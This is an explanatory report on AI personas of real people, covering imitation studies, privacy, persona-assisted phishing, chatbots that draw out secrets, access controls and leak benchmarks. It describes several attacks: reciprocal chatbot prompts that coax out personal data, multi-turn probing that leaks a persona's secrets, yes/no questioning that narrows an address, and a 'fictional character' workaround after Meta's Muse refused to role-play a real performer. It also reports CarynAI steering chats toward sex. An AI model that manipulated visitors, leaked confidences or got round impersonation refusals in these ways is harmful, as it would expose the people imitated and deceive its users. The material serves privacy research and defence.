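Shi and colleagues allowed personal questions in their study of 12 volunteers' personas. The 114 people who questioned the personas could reliably expose them by asking about recent events, such as the Super Bowl halftime show, or about where the subject was at that moment. Asking "Are you AI?" did not work. A persona with web search could now answer the Super Bowl question, but it would not normally know the subject's location. It might know about a birthday present if someone had sent a thank-you text.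 A friend would do better to ask about something the two of them had only ever discussed in person.

### Fooling friends and fooling strangers

People who don't know the person being imitated are easier to deceive. *Individual Turing Test* (Guo, Zhu et al., 2026) used ten years of one volunteer's private messages to compare five ways of imitating the volunteer. Judges saw the volunteer's real reply to a question alongside five generated ones and ranked them by how likely the volunteer was to have written each. Seven judges had been the volunteer's friends for at least three years, and five were strangers who had only a basic profile.

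The friends put the real reply first more often than any imitation, but the strangers ranked one of the imitations above it. This was a small study of one person, using a small model, but the result is plausible. A stranger can judge only whether a reply sounds right for someone with that profile, and real people often don't sound like their profiles.

In Shi and colleagues' study, people who texted the subject more often were more likely to spot the persona, but how close they were to the subject did not predict whether they would. Even friends and siblings struggled if they seldom texted the subject. A grandmother who always phones may therefore be easier to fool with a forged text than a colleague who texts every day.

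The success rates in these studies are not directly comparable. Participants in Shi and colleagues' study judged one conversation at a time and often mistook even the real person for an AI. In the Illinois game, the persona beat the real author 35% of the time, and a perfect imitation would win about half its rounds.

### Style, knowledge and prediction

A persona can sound like its subject, state correct facts about the subject's life, or predict what the subject would think or choose. It can do one of these without being able to do the others.

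Different methods improve a persona's style and its knowledge. Guo and colleagues found that fine-tuning mainly helped with everyday chat, while retrieval from old messages helped more with questions about opinions, and combining the two worked best. When asked what films the volunteer liked, the fine-tuned version named mysteries and science fiction, the retrieval version named action and fantasy, and a combined version named mostly science fiction. A stranger would probably believe any of these answers, even though they describe different tastes.

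Even style is hard to copy from a few samples. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, had six recent models imitate 100 Amazon reviewers and used software to compare the results with the originals. Most models did poorly. Gemini 3 Pro did best, but largely by copying sentences and phrases from the samples. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) also found that models struggle to imitate everyday writers from a few examples.

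Software can catch differences that people miss, so a message that software flags as an imitation might still fool a friend. A persona that imitates someone by reusing their sentences also exposes parts of their private messages to visitors. A measure that counts characteristic phrases, such as AntiSkillBench's VocabGain, could give a persona a higher score for this copying.

Prediction is the weakest of the three. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built personas from people's answers to more than 500 survey questions. They then put new questions to both the people and their personas, in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. They scored how close each persona came to its subject:

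**Accuracy = 1 − average gap between the two answers ÷ length of the scale**

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the persona answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The personas averaged 0.748, and random answers scored 0.629. The same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, so the 500 answers added very little.

Peng and colleagues also measured whether people who gave higher answers than others had personas that did the same. The average correlation was 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Personas given only demographic facts such as age, income and politics averaged 0.145. At 0.20, the personas' answers account for only about 4% of the differences between people. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better.

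Other researchers have reported much higher correlations for personas built from two-hour interviews. But Peng and colleagues point out that those researchers compared answers across questions for each person, rather than across people for each question. A persona can do well on the first comparison just by giving the answers most people would give. It is less clear how far the 0.20 correlation applies to a persona built from private messages, which may reveal things that surveys miss.

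Making a persona sound more like its subject may not improve its predictions. In *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) built personas of 710 people from recordings of their video calls with strangers. They simulated first conversations between pairs of personas, then compared the personas' ratings of how likable their partners were with the ratings the real people had given. The basic personas' ratings correlated at 0.28 with the real ones. In a later, exploratory round, training the personas on their subjects' speech and steering them toward each subject's manner cut the correlation to 0.09. But most of the altered personas' conversations repeated whole sentences, so the drop may come from clumsy methods rather than a conflict between imitating people's style and predicting their judgments.

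A persona can therefore deceive people without accurately predicting what the real person would do. A scammer who wants money from Marta's mother already knows what to ask for. The message only has to sound like Marta and include a few correct details, so the persona doesn't need to predict how Marta would vote. Someone who uses a persona to work out what Marta herself would agree to does need good predictions, and Peng's results suggest they may not get them.

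### The other 2,949 people

The lead author wrote only 39% of the messages in his archive. The rest came from the people he had talked to. The archive covers 2,949 of them, including friends, colleagues and former partners, none of whom had explicitly agreed to this.

Wellyanto and colleagues let only the lead author see the raw messages. He removed sensitive conversations by hand, which meant rereading exchanges with former partners and confidences from friends who had since died. The team replaced names with codes and watched every game in case the persona leaked something about a third party, but saw no such leaks. They destroyed the processed archive afterwards. However, the messages still went to Google's servers, and even without names they may have contained other clues to who wrote them.

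Few people could get permission from thousands of correspondents, but a few willing friends might supply the 500 training examples that were enough in Shi and colleagues' study.

Pooling messages from different relationships also causes problems. An early version of the Illinois persona that used only WhatsApp messages, mostly to family, was polite and reserved, while one that used only Tinder messages was aggressively flirty. The final version searched all six services together, so a chat with a colleague could bring up something written to or by a date. Under Nissenbaum's contextual integrity, that is a privacy problem for both the date and the author. Searching only messages from the relevant relationship would better protect both and might also make the persona more convincing.

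Connecting an AI to a message archive is now much easier. In August 2026, OpenAI released a plugin that lets ChatGPT search a Mac user's Apple Messages, draft replies and send them. Sataua (2026) reports in *ChatGPT can now search years of your texts* that the user has to approve the access, but the other people in the conversations do not. OpenAI says the plugin runs locally by default, reads messages only when the user asks for something in them, and does not index the user's history. The plugin removes much of the work of finding material for a persona, though it is not one itself.

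The security expert Paul Walsh told Sataua that the plugin can act like spyware. Dave Richardson of the security company Lookout thought that went too far, because users have to turn the plugin on, but he still saw "significant risk". A friend could always forward a message or take a screenshot, but a model can search years of conversations at once. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *ChatGPT gets all up in your iMessages* adds that people don't always know whether someone they are writing to has given a chatbot access to the conversation.

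Models may not notice these other people's interests on their own. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models on invented situations in which sharing one person's information would expose someone else's. Six recognized more than 90% of the time that the information belonged to several people. But seven scored below 74% at identifying who else was affected, and five scored below 77% at judging whether sharing was appropriate. Sharing was always inappropriate in this test, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100% on that judgment. The models were also several generations old.

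Wellyanto and colleagues want messaging services to handle consent. A service could notify the other person when someone connects an AI to their conversation, and let them refuse or later withdraw permission. This would not help once a user has exported the messages or given an AI access to a copy on their own computer. It would also be hard to apply to old archives, because some of the people in them have lost touch with the user or died.

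## Two ways to manipulate people with a persona

An attacker can question a persona to find out what its subject cares about, then use that to manipulate the real person. This can work even if the persona would never fool the subject's friends. Visitors are also at risk, because those who trust a persona may tell it their own secrets. Hardly any research on either risk uses a persona of a real person, so most of the evidence comes from studies of scam emails and of chatbots with invented identities.

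### Do personal details make a scam work better?

Phishing means sending messages that trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. Spear phishing uses details about one recipient, which a persona might help provide. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested phishing emails on 101 people with university ties who had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails. They divided the participants at random into four groups of about 25. One group got an adapted spam email, and another got an email written by human experts. For the third group, an AI tool searched the web for each person and wrote them an individual email. The fourth got similar emails that a human had checked and sometimes corrected.

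The AI's emails did as well as the experts', with 54% of recipients clicking the link, compared with 12% for the spam. But this doesn't prove that personal details made the difference. The experts sent everyone in their group the same well-written message, offering research jobs to students from any field, and it worked as well as 25 individual ones. The AI's main advantage was cost, at about four cents an email, whereas researching and writing one by hand took the team 34 minutes. The journal article *Evaluating Large Language Models' Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same click rates, so its later date does not mean newer evidence.

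The best trial since then is much larger. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, targeted 7,741 employees of a German university during its regular phishing training. Their software searched the web for each email address, and AI models running on their own computers turned the results into a profile and an email. A phishing researcher also wrote 100 individual emails by hand, spending seven minutes on each. The two trials got these click rates:

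| Email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by people | 12% | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | Not tested | 3.7% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI, checked by a person | 56% | Not tested |
| Written by an expert | 54% (one email for the group) | 24.2% (one email per person) |

The lower rates in Germany are unsurprising because the university had warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, while Heiding's participants were expecting offers from strangers.

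In a study by Czybik and colleagues, AI-tailored emails had less than twice the click rate of generic emails among people with some public information online. About 6% of the 600 such people who were sent generic emails clicked. The researchers conclude that tailoring almost triples the click rate, but their groups were not quite comparable, because the tailored emails went only to people with public information and 86% of the generic emails went to people without any.

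More information did not make the AI's emails work better. About 12% of people with short or medium profiles clicked on a tailored email, but only 6.3% of those with the longest profiles did, barely more than clicked on a generic one. Czybik and colleagues found that when the models had a lot of material, they paraphrased it and lost the concrete details. The researchers could not assign profile lengths at random, so the lower rate may also reflect that people with long profiles are more careful with email.

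The expert did far better with the same sort of information. With only 99 delivered emails, the expert's true click rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 34%, but even 17% is well above the AI's 10%. Choosing the right detail seems to matter more than having many details. The AI models were small, and a current model would probably choose better.

### Right and wrong details

A personal detail helps a manipulator only if it fits. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) showed 180 American workers AI-written phishing emails based on facts the workers had supplied about themselves. The least detailed emails mentioned only the workplace. The second level added the worker's name and job title, the third added their duties, and the fourth added a co-worker and a shared project.

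Each extra level raised the odds that people said they would click by 28%. (The odds are the share who would click divided by the share who wouldn't.) If 10% of people would click at the lowest level, about 19% would click at the highest. The participants knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so real click rates could be quite different.

Incorrect or vague details made people more suspicious, as did requests that came through the wrong channel. Details that a persona invents could have the same effect. An attacker who trusted the persona in Liu and colleagues' study and mentioned *The Room* to its subject would have exposed the deception. A persona's mistakes may therefore protect its subject a little, but nobody should rely on them.

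In another study, *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), 70 people rated AI-tailored phishing emails as less suspicious than real phishing emails and slightly less suspicious than harmless emails. The researchers considered it ethically too risky to test the emails on their intended targets. This caution is reasonable, but it means that the most personal attacks are measured less well than other kinds.

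Older people are frequent targets of fraud, but the main trial with them provides little evidence about tailoring scams to individuals. In *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written scam emails to 108 older volunteers, and 12 of them (11%) clicked on at least one. The emails were based on templates rather than research into each person, and the trial had no human-written emails for comparison.

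### Does rehearsing on a persona help?

Rehearsing on a persona could help an attacker significantly more than reading a profile, but there does not seem to be a published controlled test of this.

Such a test could start by giving two groups of people the same records about a consenting subject. Only one group would also question a persona, and the researchers would compare the groups' success with the real person. A third group should have an ordinary AI assistant that can read the records and give advice. Without that group, a better result from the persona group might only show that AI is useful for reading long records.

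The closest published example comes from Knostic, a company that sells AI security products. Knostic describes how its staff gave an AI model data from a target's social media accounts and had it produce a psychological profile, a "digital twin" of the target, and a fake friend called Alex, whose interests matched the target's. The model then simulated conversations between Alex and the target. The exercise had no participants and measured no outcome, so it illustrates the idea without testing it.

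The published example also suggests that rehearsing with a persona could make an attacker overconfident. The model had only three facts about the target: he was in his early forties, had founded a startup and liked technology. In the chat, the simulated target welcomed Alex's message and soon proposed a call. Many real founders would have ignored the message. The Illinois persona was too agreeable in much the same way.

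In *Evil Digital Twin, Too*, slides for a talk at the security conference Black Hat, Ben Sawyer and Matthew Canham predict that the method will spread, with attackers using digital twins of senior people to target those same people. This is expert argument, not a finding. The slides also present a chatbot of US Chief Justice John Roberts, built from his public speeches and writing to predict his votes, and suggest that lawyers could practice against twins of opposing counsel. Unlike most private people, though, a judge leaves a long public record of how he makes decisions.

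Some experimental evidence suggests that practice in general is useful. In *Rehearsal* (2023), some people practiced handling a conflict with a simulated opponent, while others only read or watched training material. Those who practiced behaved more cooperatively in a later conflict, although they were not significantly better at recalling the strategies. The training was meant to teach people to resolve conflicts, and the opponent was not a copy of anyone the participants would meet.

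If practice helps scammers in the same way, much of the benefit may come from talking to any realistic character. Keeping a subject's messages private would not remove that benefit. A persona of the subject could also show scammers how that particular person reacts, but Peng and colleagues' results suggest that personas predict such reactions poorly.

Other research avoids using real victims. In *Personalized Attacks of Social Engineering in Multi-turn Conversations* (2025), one AI model plays a recruiter, journalist or funder who wants private information, and another plays the victim. These simulated conversations can provide examples for training software to detect such attacks, but they cannot show whether the attacks would work on a person.

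For now, a persona is probably more dangerous as a source of facts than as a tool for practicing manipulation. In *SpearSim*, an earlier study cited by Francia and colleagues, people who knew more about a target wrote messages that deceived more recipients. A persona with access to private messages could tell an attacker about a co-worker's name, a family joke or a recent quarrel.

### Chatbots that draw out secrets

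Visitors also give information away when they talk to a persona. Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025), in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*, tested how much a chatbot can get people to disclose. Their 502 participants thought the study was about their experience of using a chatbot, and they could talk about whatever they liked. The researchers combined three freely available AI models with four sets of instructions and assigned each participant to one of the 12 resulting chatbots. One set of instructions was for an ordinary chatbot. The others used different strategies:

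- Direct: the chatbot openly asks for personal information.
- User-benefit: it helps with the person's request first, then asks.
- Reciprocal: it also offers sympathy, shares short stories about other people's experiences and promises confidentiality.

Software counted the personal details in each conversation. The researchers also looked for false details by checking what people told the chatbot against their records on the recruitment site. They confirmed 40 cases of people giving false details, which were spread very unevenly:

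| Strategy | Personal details disclosed | Confirmed cases of false details |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Very few | 3 |
| Direct | Most | 16 |
| User-benefit | About as many as direct | 17 |
| Reciprocal | Fewer than direct, many more than ordinary | 4 |

People most often gave their age, hobbies and country, followed by their gender, nationality and job title. They mentioned health and income less often. The reciprocal chatbots collected more truthful information, although they did not collect the most information. People also saw less privacy risk in talking to them than to the other two kinds, and trusted them about as much as they trusted the ordinary chatbots. For these reasons, Zhan and colleagues consider the reciprocal strategy the most effective.

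The participants' comments help explain why the reciprocal approach worked. The reciprocal chatbots' questions followed from what the person had just said, so they sounded like interest rather than data collection, and one participant said it was like chatting with a friend. The other chatbots often changed the subject abruptly. One person who wanted advice about a job had to answer questions about their name and age, and another, talking to a direct chatbot, felt "like I was being interrogated". People expressed discomfort in about a third of the conversations with direct chatbots and a fifth of those with user-benefit chatbots. Nobody reported discomfort with the reciprocal chatbots, although a few people found their stories artificial.

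People were also much more likely to give personal information in conversation than on a form. More than 90% gave some to the chatbots that asked for it, while only 24% gave any on an optional form that offered a more personalized chat in return.

### Would people tell a persona more?

None of Zhan and colleagues' chatbots imitated a person the participants knew. But their method would be just as easy to use with a persona, because it took only written instructions, which any operator could add to the persona's prompt. Sympathy from a persona would probably have a similar effect too, since the effect did not depend on who the chatbot claimed to be.

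People may disclose different amounts and types of information to a persona of someone they know than to a stranger's chatbot in a short paid study. A persona of someone's sister would have no reason to ask their age, but they might tell it about a debt or an affair, which people tell only those they trust. Such a study is a poor way to measure that kind of disclosure. A familiar identity could also make people more careful. Few employees would confide in a persona of their boss, although a son might tell a persona of his dead father things he has told nobody else.

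Zhan and colleagues studied only a single session, but time may matter as well. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025), 22 people texted two partners for a week. They believed both were human, but one was an AI with an invented life story. By the end, they trusted the AI more than the human. When each partner asked them to install a harmless app, 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human.

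The human partners had only six hours of training, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the gap may not be due to trust alone. But the participants' comments resemble those in Zhan and colleagues' study. One participant described the AI as "a very good listener", and participants sent it at least 70% of their messages. They did not know it was an AI, so the result applies more directly to a persona that poses as the real person than to one clearly labeled as an AI.

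### CarynAI

Fans of the influencer Caryn Marjorie knew they were talking to an AI, and many still told it very private things. In May 2023, Marjorie and the startup Forever Voices launched her AI companion, CarynAI, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 and cost a dollar a minute. The Conversation reports that fans spent $70,000 in the first week, while The Decoder puts the figure at more than $100,000 and says Marjorie hoped to earn about $5 million a month.

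The conversations soon became sexual. According to NDTV, users shared their most disturbing desires, and Marjorie later said some chats were so explicit they might have been illegal between two people. She said CarynAI would play along when people brought it dark fantasies, ITP Live reports. It also turned conversations to sex itself, as when a user asked about going skiing together, according to BroBible's *The AI Clone Of A 24-Year-Old Snapchat Star Went Completely Rogue*.

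CarynAI charged by the minute, so longer conversations made more money, and intimate conversations are hard to leave. There is no evidence that anyone designed it to collect secrets. Zhan and colleagues had to instruct their chatbots to be warm and attentive, but a companion chatbot is already like that because customers pay for those qualities.

Marjorie, the subject of the persona, was also harmed. She received a barrage of death threats within days of the first coverage, according to *The $1-a-minute 'virtual girlfriend' bot has seen a surge in users* (Sternlicht, 2023).

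Accounts of why it closed differ. The Conversation says Marjorie shut it down less than eight months after the launch, and ITP Live attributes this to her growing unease at how little control she had. BroBible says the service stopped when police arrested the startup's chief executive over an alleged attempt to set fire to his apartment building, and that she later sold the rights. Sawyer and Canham date the closure to October 2023 or earlier. Both explanations could be partly true, if the arrest interrupted the service and her unease made her unwilling to continue. But it is too simple to present the closure purely as her decision to stop a persona that had gone wrong.

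### Who reads the visitors' messages?

Marjorie knew about the fantasies because she had read the chat logs, many of which she found too frightening to discuss. Her fans had typed those messages to software that spoke as her, and some may not have expected her to read them. Under Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, whether her reading them violated the fans' privacy depends partly on what they had been led to expect. If CarynAI's terms mentioned that she could read the chats, few customers are likely to have noticed.

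A persona's chat logs can be more sensitive than the persona itself. CarynAI drew mainly on videos Marjorie had published, but the logs contained what thousands of men wanted from her. Anyone who obtained them could blackmail those men or use their words to write convincing scam messages. The startup's troubles raise the further concern that visitors may not know who ends up with their conversations when a persona's operator collapses or sells the rights.

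Removing names from the logs would not make them safe. Zhan and colleagues had permission to publish their participants' conversations after anonymizing them, but decided against it because details such as career moves could still identify people. They kept the conversations on their university's own computers, whereas a commercial persona's messages may pass through an app, a startup and an AI company.

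Privacy for visitors can conflict with safety for the persona's subject. A stalker can question the persona without the subject finding out if the subject never sees the logs. But if subjects can read every conversation, a nosy friend or an employer who runs a persona of themselves can read everything their friends or staff ask it.

An operator could reduce the conflict by alerting the subject only to threats or to repeated questions about their home and routine, and keeping other conversations private. The alerts would miss some dangerous visitors and flag some harmless ones. The operator should also tell visitors, before their first message, who can read the chat and how long it will be kept. Some visitors would then reasonably choose to say less.

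## Limits on who may ask and what a persona may say

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built personas of 1,052 American adults and then had to decide who could question them. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life story, their views on race, and whether they or people close to them had ever been arrested. Each persona's prompt contains that participant's transcript. The Stanford-led team wanted other scientists to use the collection, which it calls the agent bank, for example to test a policy on simulated people.

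The researchers replaced participants' names with pseudonyms but warned participants that a life story is hard to make anonymous. They worried about leaks and about misuse of participants' identities. In the worst case they described, someone would manipulate a persona to produce a defamatory statement and attribute it to the real person.

### Group totals and individual answers

The original plan had two levels of access. At the open level, academic researchers who signed a usage agreement could run the study's own surveys and experiments on a group of personas, such as women over 60, and see only totals for the group. They could suggest new questions, which the team would review. At the restricted level, researchers could ask anything and see each persona's answer, but the team had to approve their project first. To get approval, they had to explain the project's purpose and how it might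 harm the participants.

Neither level included the interviews. The personas would stay on a Stanford server, and researchers would send their questions to it. Stanford could then record the questions, tighten the rules or end a researcher's access, which it could not do after handing over a file. Park and colleagues also discussed requiring each researcher to get approval from their institution's ethics board. They thought this would protect participants better but slow down fields such as machine learning, where researchers don't usually need such approval.

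Fixed questions stop a researcher from identifying a participant by probing for details. Group totals hide each persona's answer, but a researcher can sometimes work it out by comparing two totals. Suppose a researcher asks how many of 50 personas would say they had used illegal drugs, and the total is 20. The researcher then leaves out the group's only member over 80, and the total falls to 19, so the missing persona must have said yes. Both groups are large, so a minimum group size would not prevent this. The server would have to refuse overlapping requests or add small random errors to the totals, and the plan mentions neither. The persona's answer would only be a model's prediction, but it could still embarrass the person if it became known.

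### Logs and withdrawal

Park and colleagues also planned an audit log of how researchers used the personas. According to *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), participants can see what their personas are doing and have "complete control" over them. In their plan, the researchers describe the log only as a way for their team to monitor use, so it is unclear what participants can see.

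Participants can withdraw at any time, and the team promises to honor withdrawal requests for 25 years after the study "to the best of our ability". Someone who took part at 18 would be only 43 when that commitment ended. The team also promises to tell participants about major advances in AI that affect their privacy. This matters because nobody could consent in 2024 to inferences that only a later model can make.

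Participants can easily withdraw when a persona works from a prompt, because deleting the transcript disables it. But the team has since fine-tuned a model on participants' interviews and survey answers, and removing someone from that model would require retraining it. Stanford also cannot delete answers that other researchers have already saved.

### What has changed since 2024

According to the project's code page, *genagents*, the full agent bank was not public in late 2024, and group results would follow "in the coming months". Under the arrangement described in a November 2026 revision of the study, academic researchers can apply for participants' survey answers without their names, a table of demographic details, and each persona's answers to the same surveys. The team has not released the interviews or the personas built from them. The revised supplement's table of contents no longer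 lists the two-level plan, so it is unclear whether anyone outside the team can still ask a persona their own questions.

Under the new arrangement, outsiders can see individual answers but cannot choose the questions, so they cannot probe. However, someone who knew that a neighbor had taken part might recognize the neighbor in the data by age, region and education, then read the neighbor's answers about religion and politics. Stanford also cannot log what people do with data on their own computers.

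Joon Sung Park and two of his co-authors on the study, Percy Liang and Michael Bernstein, founded Simile, which sells simulations of real people. *To know what your customers think, just ask their AI twins* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, reports that investors valued Simile at $2 billion in July. One client, CVS Health, used personas of 400,000 people to study why patients don't take their medicine.

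According to the article, Simile built its first model from two-hour interviews with 1,000 people chosen to represent the population. This description closely resembles the Stanford study, but Park and colleagues state that Stanford holds all the study's data, that participants consented only to academic use, and that nobody has used the interviews or personas commercially. Simile may have run its own interviews, or the article may have confused the two projects. Participants have little way to check how their data is used, which is a weakness of any rule that limits its use to certain purposes. A log of those uses that participants could read would help.

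### What Delphi and Viven offer

Commercial personas often represent the customers themselves or their employees. Delphi lets people publish several versions of their persona, each with its own purpose, documents and price (Delphi, 2024). A consultant could offer a free version based on published articles and a paid one that also uses private notes. In a later post, Delphi (2024) adds that owners control who has access, and can either read every conversation or make visitors completely anonymous.

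Viven makes a persona of each employee so that colleagues can question it when the employee is unavailable. AI News (2025) reports that Viven decides what to share according to who is asking whom, which the company calls "pairwise context and privacy". A finance director might get a budget figure that a new designer would not. Employees can also see every question that colleagues have asked their persona. Toolradar, a software directory, lists access rules based on job roles and an option to run the system on the employer's own computers.

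| | Stanford's original plan | Delphi | Viven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Academic researchers who sign up or get approval | Anyone the owner admits | Colleagues, depending on their role |
| What limits the answers | Fixed questions and group totals, unless the team approves more | Separate documents for each audience | Rules for each pair of people |
| Who sees the questions | Stanford, and possibly the subjects | The owner, unless visitors are anonymous | The subject |
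| How it ends | The subject withdraws, within 25 years | The owner exports or deletes the data | Unsettled when an employee leaves |

The last row reflects a promise on Delphi's help pages and a question from Josh Bersin, a workplace analyst and Viven user, about who owns a senior employee's persona after they leave. Read AI, another maker of employee personas, focuses on forged requests. Its assistant checks that an email came from the address it shows, and uses a person's data only when that person is an authenticated participant in the thread, so they should also see what the assistant discloses.

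These are mostly the companies' own descriptions, and none includes a leak rate. The important difference is that Delphi's separate versions keep private documents away from the public persona altogether, while Viven, according to AI News, relies at least partly on its models to detect what is private.

### Withholding a secret, or asking the model to keep it

*PrivacyBench* (Mukhopadhyay, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models keep secrets they can see. The researchers generated about 32,000 documents for 48 invented people in four communities, including messages, blog posts, shopping records and chats with AI assistants. Some documents contained secrets, such as a planned resignation or a surprise party, and the researchers recorded whom each person had told.

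Five models then each played these people, using retrieval to look up relevant documents. Another model questioned them for up to ten rounds, either asking about the secret directly or steering the conversation toward it. In the researchers' example of steering, a chat about 1980s music leads the persona to mention an '80s-themed surprise party. A leak counted only if the persona revealed the whole secret to someone who wasn't supposed to know it. The researchers ran the test with and without an instruction to protect the person's secrets. The leak rates for direct questions were:

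| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18.7% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 30B | 19.3% | 6.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26.6% | 10.1% |
| Kimi K2 | 14.6% | 18.1% |

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that the instruction reduced leaks from 15.8% of conversations to 5.1% across both kinds of questioning. A plain average of the models' listed rates shows a similar drop, from 16.2% to 6.1%. One sentence in a prompt helps a lot, but it is unreliable, since it made direct questioning more successful with Kimi K2.

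The models sometimes leaked secrets while playing a character, even though they could recognize them as confidential. In a separate test, the researchers showed the five models 161 snippets, each containing a secret, and asked whether anything in each one was confidential. Four models identified every secret, and the fifth missed one.

The instruction also had no effect on the search. In about 62% of turns with someone who should not know a secret, the search retrieved a document containing one, with or without the instruction. It selected text related to the conversation regardless of who was asking, so keeping the secret depended entirely on the model withholding it.

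Even a 5% leak rate is high for a persona that people can question repeatedly. If each conversation had an independent 5% risk, a visitor who tried 14 times would have a slightly better than even chance of getting the secret. Real attempts are not fully independent, because an approach that fails once will probably fail again, but a visitor can change the approach. The test also didn't count hints and partial leaks, which might be all an attacker needs.

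These were mostly small or inexpensive models from 2025, and current ones may do better. But Microsoft's *Reducing Privacy leaks in AI* reports that turning fixed test questions into more realistic, live tasks for AI agents revealed substantially higher privacy risks.

It is safer to keep the secret from the model. Software can check who the visitor is, then search only the records that this visitor may see. A visitor can't get the model to quote a message it never received, however cleverly they word the question. Real messages don't come with a list of who may read them, but a workable default would be to search only the subject's public posts and the subject's exchanges with that visitor. An operator who condenses old messages into summaries would need a separate summary for each audience, because a summary of everything could reveal to one friend a secret shared with another.

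Choosing which sources a persona can draw on matters most for facts that no visitor needs. A persona can answer questions about an engineer's code reviews without access to the engineer's family messages. Leaving those messages out also protects the relatives who wrote them.

### Ten answers that reveal a street

Withholding a single fact is not always enough, and refusing to state it is weaker still. Suppose that the persona of Marta, the invented hospital worker, has her address and an instruction never to reveal it. Her city has 1,024 streets. A visitor asks whether she lives north of the river, and the persona answers, because a yes or no is not an address. The visitor then asks whether she lives east of the railway. If each answer rules out half of the remaining streets:

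**Streets left = 1,024 ÷ 2ⁿ**, where *n* is the number of answers

Five answers narrow the possibilities to 32 streets, and ten narrow them to one. The visitor can do this without convenient landmarks by asking questions such as "Does your street's name come before M in the alphabet?"

A limit of five questions per account would leave a visitor with 32 possible streets. But the visitor could open a second account and use five more questions to narrow those 32 to Marta's street. Admitting only named visitors would make this harder, as long as someone checks the names. Checking names also discourages the anonymous strangers whom Florence tried to attract, but it can't stop two friends who use their real names from combining their answers.

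A real persona would give some wrong answers. If each answer had an independent 90% chance of being right, all ten would be right only about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The visitor could ask each question three times and use the majority answer, which would raise the chance to about 75% but take 30 questions. A limit on questions is therefore worthwhile, even though it only slows people down. However, the errors don't protect the public, since a wrong answer could send the visitor to a stranger's street.

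Refusals can also reveal the answer. If the persona says "no" to every wrong street and "I'd rather not say" to the right one, the refusal confirms the street. The persona must refuse all questions about Marta's location, whatever the true answer is, including questions about buses, landmarks and the walk to the allotment. The operator could also count the persona's answers on this topic across all visitors and have it stop answering after two or three.

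On Delphi, a persona set to high "strictness" discusses only topics its owner has trained it on, and it can give a preset reply to unwelcome questions, Science News Explores reports. This could have helped with CarynAI, whose users steered it well outside its intended subjects. Henry Shevlin, the philosopher who hopes to use a persona for office hours, doubts that such settings can fully control a generative model, partly because users find ways around them.

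The best way to protect Marta's address is not to give it to the persona, although a model could still guess her neighborhood from her posts about the bus and the allotment.

### Logs, labels and end dates

Showing subjects what visitors have asked makes it harder to study them in secret. Viven presents its question history as a deterrent, and it probably is one in an office, where an employee who asks a colleague's persona about her health will see her the next day. It would deter a stranger with a throwaway account much less, and Delphi's anonymous setting removes most of the deterrent. Subjects also learn of a leak from the log only after it has happened.

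To address deception, a label should at least make clear that the visitor is talking to an AI. Visitors would also benefit from knowing who runs the persona, whether the subject agreed to it, how old its records are and who can read the chat. A label such as "Made by a former employer from messages up to 2024" would give visitors much better reason for caution than "AI can make mistakes".

A label does not stop a persona from revealing facts, nor does it stop visitors from confiding in it, as CarynAI's visitors did. Labels also get lost when someone copies a reply into an email or posts a screenshot. Repeating the label during a conversation, and before any answer about the subject's private life or opinions, would help more than a single notice at the start.

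End dates limit the harm from old information and old permissions. An ex-husband should not keep the access he had during the marriage, and a persona should not describe a job its subject left years ago as current. In PrivacyBench, relationships have start and end dates, so a manager's connection to an employee ends when the employee changes jobs. A real system could similarly make each visitor's access expire unless the subject renews it. The operator could also delete the persona on a set date, which would settle Bersin's question about departed employees in advance. But deletion on a set date would be a poor rule for a widow who talks to a persona of her husband, so the right period depends on the persona's purpose.

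### When an AI company refuses to play a real person

A general chatbot can often play a real person on request, so a visitor may not need a purpose-built persona. The chatbot's developer can set limits. OpenAI, for example, says it trains its models to decline requests for private information about real people, such as addresses. A rule about imitating people is harder to enforce, as a November 2026 test of Meta's chatbot, Muse, shows.

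Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This:' Muse Sexts While Roleplaying as Real People*, reports that the adult performer Vanniall tested Muse after fans told her they had "practiced" talking to her with chatbots. Posing as a fan, she asked Muse to play her at a convention, and it agreed. When she asked that the character never say no, Muse refused. She then suggested that it research what she does in her work and have the character consent to that. It refused again, replying that her work boundaries "aren't personal consent to this roleplay".

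Muse still created a "fictional" character who was indistinguishable from Vanniall. The role-play became sexually explicit, and the character agreed to every advance. Muse's refusals followed the right principle, but only while the character was officially Vanniall. JanitorAI's ban on renamed copies of private people is meant to close this gap, but such a rule is harder to apply, because novels and satire also borrow from real people, and a model can't always detect which details identify someone.

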